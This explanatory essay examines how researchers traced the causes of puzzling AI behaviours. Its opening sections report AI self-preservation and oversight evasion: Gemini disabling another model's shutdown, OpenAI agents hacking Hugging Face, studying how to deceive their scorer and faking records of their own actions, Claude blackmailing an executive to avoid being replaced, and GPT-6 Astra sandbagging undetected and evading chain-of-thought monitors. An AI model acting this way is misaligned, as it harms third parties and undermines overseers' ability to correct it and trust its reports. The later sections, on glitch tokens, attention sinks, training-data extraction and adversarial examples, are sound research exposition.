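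These investigations explain Gemini's behaviour at the input level rather well, but it is less clear how far the explanation extends to other models and settings. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most of Palisade's results for twelve of its models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. By contrast, Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which, in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another model it had previously worked well with. Dawn Song, who led the work, told Fortune that her prompts had not stressed the importance of completing the task. A conflict between finishing a task and allowing one's own shutdown can't easily explain this result.

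### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

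Outsiders rarely get as much access as OpenAI gave these investigators. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on a message board they improvised. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

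METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than to steal the answers to their test. Each task required the agent to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a target program, and to do so through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible by that route, but within hours the agents had found a way to work out any flag without breaking into the target, so they already had the answers.

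The agents did not use the flags, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

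METR also used AI to classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. At least 86 must therefore have shown both, so these counts hardly separate the two motives. The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. What the agents already knew is better evidence than these percentages, because an agent that keeps searching after it has the answer is probably searching for something else.

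The classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the classifier often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the classifier had lied. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of some of their own actions, although METR found only small and obvious trials of the technique. METR called its answers preliminary and said it was less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

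Investigators could test METR's conclusion by repeating the exercise and telling the agents truthfully that the scorer checks only the flag. If METR is right, most agents should then submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. METR reported no such run. It could not have used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The agreed scope of METR's investigation also did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. Many of the agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another, but the scope did not cover that question either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent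 root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks a fuller inquiry should address, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic has looked further into training in its work on blackmail. In 2025 it put models in charge of a fictional company's email. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Opus 4 read messages revealing that the company would shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose him, in up to 96% of runs in some versions of the scenario. Anthropic tested 16 models and found harmful behaviour in models from several developers, although Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had not seen it in real use.

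Conflicting instructions explain the blackmail less well than they explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, an essay sympathetic to that explanation, acknowledges that the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail, and that the blackmail continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts.

In May 2026, at least ten months after the experiments became public, Anthropic published an account of the cause, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude well behaved might have rewarded the wrong thing. The behaviour might have spread from another part of training, as happens in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow fault makes a model misbehave widely. Or the safety training might have had a gap,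 leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial training on text.

The researchers now think the behaviour was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools, so it had little practice at behaving well when it could act independently. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as an AI in science fiction might.

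They supported this with several experiments. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour more firmly to the character called Claude than to AIs in general. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not mention blackmail.

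In other runs, the team trained Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. Training on examples in which the AI only behaved well reduced the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked about as well.

These results, like other successful repairs, are weak evidence of the cause, because stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whether or not stories about bad ones had produced it. Kutasov and colleagues don't report pretraining a model without the bad stories. They ruled out the other two explanations partly because behaviour improved during reinforcement learning. But the runs they describe used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement is little evidence of whether training for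 other skills had contributed.

The technical account is fairly cautious, and its authors say they can't fully explain several of their findings. Anthropic's public statements were firmer. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports the company's view that the behaviour came primarily from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The experiments make this explanation plausible but don't establish it.

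### Whether to believe the written reasoning

All these investigations relied at some point on what the models had written about their own behaviour, and these accounts may not show what produced the behaviour. For example, when Palisade put the instruction to allow shutdown in the user's message, models often explained that they had ignored it because instructions from the developer ranked higher. But when Palisade moved the instruction into the developer's message, the models sabotaged the shutdown more often, so respect for the developer can't explain their behaviour.

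Palisade had asked for those explanations afterwards because OpenAI does not show users its models' chains of thought. A chain of thought should be better evidence, because the model produces it before acting and can use it to choose what to do. The Hugging Face transcripts give some further reason to trust it. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found that they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR suspects this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which could teach a model to write whatever reasoning the grader rewards.

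This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that just telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

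OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company found no sign that the model was hiding encoded reasoning in ordinary text. But Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

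Some outside experts worry more about where the design of these models is heading. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), these experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until none of a model's reasoning was readable. They did not necessarily think the technique had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

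However, an investigator can test a motive without trusting what the model writes. DeepMind took its hypothesis from Gemini's chain of thought, then changed the instructions to remove the conflict and counted what the model did. If the stated concern for the task had been only a rationalisation, this change might not have affected the model's behaviour. The same method works on a model that writes nothing, but the investigator then has to think of possible motives without a chain of thought to draw on.

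Re-runs have their own weakness, because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. DeepMind looked at the runs where Gemini failed to comply and found that it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle in 33% of those without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. Palisade noted that Anthropic's models showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real. The investigators know about these suspicions only because the models wrote them down.

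## Mechanisms found years after release

Most of the investigations described so far began because users or testers noticed something wrong. Other odd behaviour attracts no complaints and can remain in a widely used model for years until somebody finds it by accident. Researchers have since found at least part of the mechanism in several such cases. These cases fairly well support the claim that engineers will find the cause in time, if five years counts as "in time".

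### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number on the list, so the model receives numbers instead of letters. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words become single tokens, and rare words stay in pieces. The developer does this before training the network, and the sample may differ from the text that the network later learns from.

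Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in all the network's later calculations. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. Embeddings start random and training adjusts them, so tokens with related meanings usually end up with similar numbers.

OpenAI built a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, released in February 2019, and reused it for GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody seems to have published anything about its worst entries until February 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, described finding them by accident. They were sorting embeddings into clusters and looking up the token nearest each centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings kept turning up whatever the cluster, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". They found little in a web search,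 so they asked ChatGPT about " SolidGoldMagikarp" and got a bewildering answer.

They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the same test on the few thousand tokens that the first model seemed to get wrong. Both models had trouble with 374 tokens. Of these, 241 were fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT turned into "physics". The other 133 or so were stranger. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The GPT-3 model answered some requests with insults or claims that it couldn't hear, and one with "You are a banana."

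In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins gave three older models a few examples of repetition and then a string to repeat. GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, repeated all 100 ordinary words and all 100 nonsense strings but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens, so a string's unfamiliarity was not enough to cause the failure. The tokenizer breaks a nonsense string into familiar pieces, which the network can copy, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" reaches the network as a single unit with a single embedding.

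The discoverers offered a "possible, partial explanation". The text used to build the vocabulary seemed to include web-shop code, game logs and Reddit threads, but OpenAI had selected the training text more carefully, so some tokens entered the vocabulary and then hardly appeared in training. Commenters on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* traced several of the strings to usernames on r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time. These users had posted so often that their names became tokens, and a filter for worthwhile text would probably have removed their posts from the training data. This explanation is convincing but unconfirmed, because OpenAI released neither dataset.

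Filtering can't be the only reason some tokens are rare in training text. The token " practition" appears only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, in OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text. The letters are common, but the tokenizer nearly always joins them into " practitioner", which has its own token, so the shorter token almost never appears in training.

### How Land and Bartolo tested the explanation

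The explanation predicts that the weights for unused tokens should look unusual. At the end of its calculation the network has a list of activations $h$, which it compares with a row of weights $u_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, and the scores become probabilities $p_j$. For the loss that the network minimises in training, the gradient on each row is

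$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j} = (p_j - y_j)\,h$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if token $j$ really came next and 0 if it did not. For a token that never appears, $y_j$ is always 0. Every training step then changes its row by $-\eta\,p_j h$, which makes the token less likely in that context. All the unused tokens undergo much the same sequence of changes, so their rows end up pointing in much the same direction. The input embedding has the opposite problem. If a token never appears in the input, the loss supplies no gradient for its embedding at all.

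GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers for its input and output embeddings. One commenter pointed out that this accounts for much of the clustering that Rumbelow and Watkins saw, since training changed some embeddings only through the output side. But GPT-J has separate tables, and the strange tokens also clustered around the centre of its input embeddings. In the largest GPT-2, they lay unusually far from the centre. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have started from different random values, but did not test this.

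Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned the shared direction into a detector. Most models contain some tokens that certainly never occurred in training. GPT-J, for instance, has 143 dummy entries which only pad its vocabulary to a round 50,400. The method averages the output rows of such tokens to get a reference $r$, then measures how far every other row points away from it:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot r}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}$$

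This is the cosine distance. It is 0 for two rows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Suppose that rows had only two numbers and the reference were $(2, 0)$. A suspicious token with the row $(1.8, 0.2)$ would have a distance of

$$1 - \frac{1.8 \times 2}{1.811 \times 2} \approx 0.006$$

An ordinary word with the row $(0.6, 1.5)$ would have a distance of about 0.63. The detector would flag the suspicious token without anyone having to read it or guess where it came from.

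A token with a small distance is only a candidate. Land and Bartolo tested roughly the closest 2% of each vocabulary by prompting the model to repeat each token. They confirmed a candidate only if the model gave it a probability below 1% every time.

EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX 20B on the same large dataset, the Pile, but GPT-J used GPT-2's vocabulary, while GPT-NeoX used a new one built from the Pile. If a mismatch between vocabulary and training text causes glitch tokens, GPT-J should have many more of them. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 of 999 candidate glitch tokens in GPT-J and 10 of 993 in GPT-NeoX. The models also differ in size, but it is hard to see why size alone would produce a twentyfold gap.

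They also checked the detector against OLMo, whose developer published its training data, by counting how often each token occurred. The tokens the detector flagged tended to be rare in that data. This training-level explanation is well tested, and anybody with the weights can check it.

### The tokens that later models kept

Knowing the cause did not get rid of the tokens. On 14 February 2023, nine days after their first post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. Yet Land and Bartolo found similar tokens in closed models up to GPT-4o, which was released 15 months later with a new vocabulary. According to OpenAI's documentation, its two open-weight *gpt-oss* models from 2025 use an extended version of that vocabulary, so outsiders can search their weights for strings likely to cause unexpected behaviour in the closed models. When asked to repeat the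 Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, several of them from this year, and classed between 11.86% and 19.50% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens. Their definition is much broader than the one behind GPT-J's count of 200. A token counts if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or state how many characters it has, and many models miscount letters in ordinary words. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 failed on 15,878 tokens and the 8-billion version on 22,026, although they share a vocabulary, so some of the failures reflect the smaller model's limits.

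Their repair also tests the cause, because it gives the model the same text as a different sequence of tokens. For example, one model misidentified "fortawesome", the name of a set of icons, as a game about building forts, but answered correctly when it received the name as different tokens. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge fixed between 38% and 44% of glitch tokens in three models. When Tang and colleagues searched for the best sequence for each token, they fixed an average of 85% across all ten models, measured on prompts not used in the search. Since the characters stayed the same, the problem in those cases must come from the token.

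The same experiments suggest that developers keep glitch tokens in the vocabulary because normal tokens can depend on them. It therefore makes more sense to fix a vocabulary before training. In one version of Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Removing the last merge for every glitch token in that model repaired 41% of them but broke so many normal tokens that the overall failure rate rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

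Tang and colleagues cite reports of the problem in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the Claude case looks different. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes strange replies to short messages that refer to text below when there is none. In these replies, Claude seems to continue the user's message. Hruss suspects that the model is completing what looks like an unfinished prompt. If so, the odd output isn't caused by a rare token, and people have begun to use "glitch" for problems with different causes.

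### Why "distribute"?

The explanation covers why ChatGPT stumbled over " SolidGoldMagikarp", but nobody seems to have shown why it said "distribute" rather than another word. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, sorted the odd outputs into categories and agreed closely on which output belonged where. Their categories make the behaviour easier to describe but don't explain why a model gives a particular answer. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) restated the cause and still called the behaviour unpredictable.

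ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A commenter found that it also treated other names from the counting forum as numbers, and suggested that this was because the names had nearly always appeared among numbers. This is plausible, but it requires the names to have appeared in the training data at least occasionally, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had filtered them all out.

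The string " newcom" is harder to explain. Rumbelow and Watkins looked at many thousands of GPT-3's answers to prompts containing anomalous tokens and estimated that " newcom" appeared in about 15% of them. It is an ordinary piece of "newcomer", and the model could repeat it without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not produce it in this way, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so the two researchers could not investigate further and called the behaviour mysterious.

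A later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that "we now understand the mechanism", because the network maps such tokens to "more or less random features". This is right about the general case, but the embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" is fixed once training ends, and the calculation that leads from it to "distribute" could be traced. One commenter proposed shifting a strange token's embedding a little at a time to map where the model could repeat the token and where it could not. This would have needed GPT-3's weights. Outsiders could no longer even prompt the old models after OpenAI withdrew them in January 2024. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* index includes a post from that month about "the final days of open GPT-3 research".

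### Why models attend to the first token

Glitch tokens affect a few hundred strings that hardly anyone types, while attention sinks, which users never see, occur in nearly every sentence that most language models process.

Language models move information between tokens through attention. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and for the token it is currently processing, a head gives every token so far a score $s_i$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head outputs a weighted average of lists of numbers, called values, that the tokens supply:

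$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

An attention head's attention weights always add up to 1. A head that links verbs to their subjects, for example, must therefore distribute its full weight over the text even when the current token is a comma and the text contains nothing relevant.

Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that this happens even in sequences of random tokens. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, but the first token's value vector tends to be small, so a head can output almost nothing by putting nearly all its weight there.

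Researchers took years to work this out, and several were studying something else at the time. In 2019 Clark and colleagues, in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that many heads in Google's language model BERT attended mostly to the marker between sentences, and guessed that this was a way of doing nothing. In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues were trying to store large models in 8-bit numbers to save memory. Their paper *LLM.int8()* reported that the method failed in models above a certain size because a few activations had become far larger than the rest. These made up about 0.1% of the total, but setting them to zero raised the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600% or more.

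Xiao and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to handle endless conversations by remembering only the latest tokens. When the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity was 5,158, which means that the output was useless. Keeping the first four tokens of the text and the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40. When the researchers replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the model needed tokens in the first positions, but it made little difference which tokens they were.

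A small calculation suggests why the failure was so abrupt. Suppose the first token has a score of 6 and 99 later tokens each have a score of 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403$, the first token gets $403/502$, or 80%, of the weight. If the program discards it, the other 99 share all the weight, and each gets about five times as much as before. A head that had added almost nothing to the output now adds a large average of irrelevant tokens.

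The outsized activations turned out to have a related explanation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2024) found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than others, mostly at the first token or at punctuation. Setting them to zero wrecked Llama 2's performance, but fixing them at their average value left it almost unchanged. This showed that the network needed them to be large, even though they carried hardly any information about the text. Sun and colleagues proposed that they served as a constant bias for attention. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) recounts that when Sun and colleagues tested this by giving a model explicit, learnable bias terms, the massive activations never formed.

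### Competing accounts of the sink

By early 2024 researchers had good evidence for what a sink does, but they still disagree about why training produces one.

One account attributes attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. If the weights could add up to any amount, a head could output nothing without using a sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) reports that no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters trained this way. The experiment tests the account very directly, but only in small models.

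*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that the sink is useful in its own right. Each attention layer blends the representations of different tokens, and after dozens of layers they could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token leaves them unchanged. If this explanation is right, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. When the researchers trained small models on texts of different lengths, longer texts produced more sinks. In Meta's Llama 3.1, the proportion of heads with strong sinks rose from about 46% in the smallest version to about 78% in the largest, but this is weaker evidence because the versions differ in more than depth.

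These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. One explains why a head must attend somewhere, and the other explains what the network gains when a head adds nothing. Removing the softmax constraint from a large, deep model would show whether the model still limits the blending in some other way.

Qiu and colleagues (2025), on Alibaba's Qwen team, ran a similar experiment in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They multiplied each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so that a head could be switched off directly. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the models performed slightly better. The result fits the softmax account well, but it doesn't count against Barbero's, because a gate can limit blending as effectively as a sink can. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits gating and clipping of attention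 to a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and colleagues, published when the problem drew little interest outside model compression.

OpenAI made a simpler change to its gpt-oss models. Each attention head adds a learned term to the denominator of its softmax, so the weights on real tokens can add up to less than 1. Developers can evidently design around the sink while its purpose is still disputed.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the sink to a few early blocks of the network that respond to one particular direction in a token's activations. The response is roughly quadratic, so doubling the input quadruples the output, and a token that lines up with this direction acquires enormous values, which later layers pass along. Before each attention step, the network rescales every token's activations to a standard size. If a token has one activation of 1,000 and 4,095 others of about 1,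 rescaling reduces the large one to about 64 and the rest to about 0.06. Any two tokens with the same huge activation therefore give the next layer nearly identical inputs, whatever words they came from, and a head can learn to attend to that fixed pattern.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also finds that the massive activations emerge abruptly, within one layer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* places the jump around the second layer of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, where attention to the first token rises together with the size of that token's activations. The paper treats the large activations as the trigger, but both increases could have a common cause. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes an experiment in which researchers weakened the training signal that passes through the values. This suppressed the massive activations, but the sinks persisted.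 So massive activations may be the usual way a network builds a sink, but they can't be the only way.

### How repetition defeats the model

The work on sinks unexpectedly helped explain a failure in ChatGPT. In November 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT, when told to repeat a single word indefinitely, would eventually drift into unrelated text. Some of this text was copied verbatim from training data and included people's contact details. The paper established how to provoke the failure and how much data leaked, but did not explain why repetition caused it.

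Yona and colleagues, in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, connected it to attention sinks in March 2025. To build a sink, the network has to recognise which token comes first. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so the first layer's attention simply outputs that token's own value, $v$. Now consider a word after a very long run of copies of itself. In Llama models a token's position affects the scores but not the values, so all the copies supply the same $v$, and

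$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i = v \sum_i \alpha_i = v$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the result doesn't depend on how the head distributes them across the copies. The layers above receive similar input for the thousandth copy and for the first token of a text.

Real conversations contain other text before the repetitions, so the resemblance develops gradually. If a head spread its weight evenly, 50 tokens of instructions would still get half the weight after 50 repetitions, but only 5% after 950. At some point an early layer starts to give the repeated words the massive activations that normally only the first token gets. Later heads then have attention sinks throughout the text, and the model stops carrying out its task.

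Yona and colleagues tested this in two ways. They edited the part of the network responsible, which restored the model's ability to repeat words with little effect on its other abilities. They also used the mechanism to correctly predict that certain sequences without any exact repetition would cause the same failure. The second test is more impressive because an explanation made up to fit the original observation would be unlikely to predict the new cases.

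Their explanation covers why an open-weight model goes off task. It explains less about why the text that follows is sometimes memorised training data, which was the alarming part. Applying the explanation to ChatGPT, where the leak was found, is also an inference from a similar design, because the evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Rumbelow and Watkins had also noticed in 2023 that GPT-3 could give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable token. It answered one request with "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. They guessed that tiny rounding errors were deciding between answers with nearly equal probabilities. A commenter replied that ordinary prompts had the same problem. Another rightly asked why the rounding errors would differ between runs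 with the same weights and prompt.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a good explanation of why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, $1000 + 4 + 4$ gives 1000 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1010 if it adds the two 4s first. A server processes many people's requests in a batch, and the software changes the order of its additions depending on the batch's size. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

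The company sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 giving his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The company then rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds on one test that took the ordinary software 26.

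This is a system-level cause, but unlike the serving faults that Anthropic described in the same month, it involved no broken component. All 80 answers were correct arithmetic within the precision that the developers had chosen. Rumbelow and Watkins had been right about the rounding, but they could not explain why it varied without taking the batch size into account.

### How long the explanations took

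The table gives two lags for each case, one from the release of an early model or product with the behaviour and one from an early published report. Both are approximate because informal reports may be older.

| Behaviour | Early release | Early report | Tested explanation | Lag from release | Lag from report | Who explained it | Open weights needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | GPT-2, February 2019 | February 2023 | May 2024 | 5 years 3 months | 15 months | Outsiders | Yes |
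| Attention sinks | BERT, October 2018 | June 2019 | September 2023 to February 2024, in part | About 5 years | Over 4 years | Academics and Meta staff, using Meta's models | Yes |
| Repeated-word failure | ChatGPT, November 2022 | November 2023 | March 2025 | Over 2 years | 16 months | Outsiders | Yes |
| Different answers at temperature zero | GPT-3, June 2020 | February 2023 | September 2025 | 5 years 3 months | 2 years 7 months | Outsiders | Yes, and open serving software |

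The delay before a public explanation may overstate how long it took anyone to understand the problem. Insiders told Rumbelow and Watkins that the rounding errors were already known, and whoever changed ChatGPT nine days after their post may have fully understood glitch tokens. OpenAI published no account of either. Its engineers could have run Land and Bartolo's test on GPT-3 at any time after 2020, while nobody outside the company could.

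Outsiders explained these behaviours using models they could inspect. Three of the four behaviours attracted notice in OpenAI's closed products, but the decisive experiments used GPT-J, Llama or Qwen, and each required reading the weights, editing them or running the model on the researchers' own machines. The explanations apply to the closed products only to the extent that the designs are similar. It was safe to assume this similarity for GPT-3's vocabulary, which OpenAI had already published with GPT-2, but it is less safe for a model whose developer keeps its design secret.

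## Long-running scientific puzzles about neural networks

Glitch tokens and attention sinks took years to explain partly because hardly anyone was looking for a cause, but lack of attention doesn't explain every delay. Adversarial examples have been a major research topic for over a decade, and researchers still disagree about why they exist. Batch normalization, grokking and in-context learning have also been studied extensively, and in each case an early explanation either failed a later test or applied more narrowly than people had assumed.

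### Adversarial examples and the linear explanation

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest alteration $r$ that would produce the wrong label:

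$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) showed that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. The researchers found such a change for every image they tried. With such changes, they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich".

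Alterations designed to fool a network did much more harm than random noise. Those with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy on handwritten digits to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%. The alterations also transferred between networks. Digits altered to fool one small network caused errors 20.3% of the time in another network of a different size, while stronger random noise caused none. Szegedy and colleagues thought of the network as a very irregular function and suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", regions that the network gets wrong but that ordinary images almost never fall into.

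A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, although two of the three had worked on the earlier paper. They thought that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so an alteration $\eta$ changes the total by $w^\top \eta$:

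$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ raises the weighted sum of the pixels most by adding $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one. If there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. With 10,000 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 per pixel, the rise is 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by only about 0.1. This explains why random noise is much less harmful than an attack and, if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, why attacks transfer between them.

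The fast gradient sign method, a quick attack suggested by this argument, moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. It raised one digit classifier's error rate to 89.4%. Training the same kind of network on such examples lowered the rate to 17.9%, so the explanation also had a practical use. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the explanation "currently generally accepted" while proposing a rival. The pockets idea had lost support by then. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), it lost more when researchers found that adversarial examples fill dense regions instead of lying at isolated points.

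Nobody seems to have tested the linear explanation's main assumption directly for five years. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If Goodfellow and colleagues were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) calculated every region that the straight line between the two images passes through. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction.

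Sotoudeh and Thakur also tested a weaker version of the assumption, in which the network's slope stays roughly constant from one region to the next. The slopes along the line differed from the slope at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were more linear than ordinary ones, which counts against the theory that linearity makes networks vulnerable. The networks tested were small, but they were of the kind the theory was supposed to cover. The fast gradient sign method still works on them because it only has to find a harmful direction, so its success was weaker evidence for the theory than it had seemed.

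### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to the data rather than the network. They started with an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class at random. If the photograph showed a dog and the target was "cat", for example, they altered it just enough for the classifier to identify it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered set looks like normal photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

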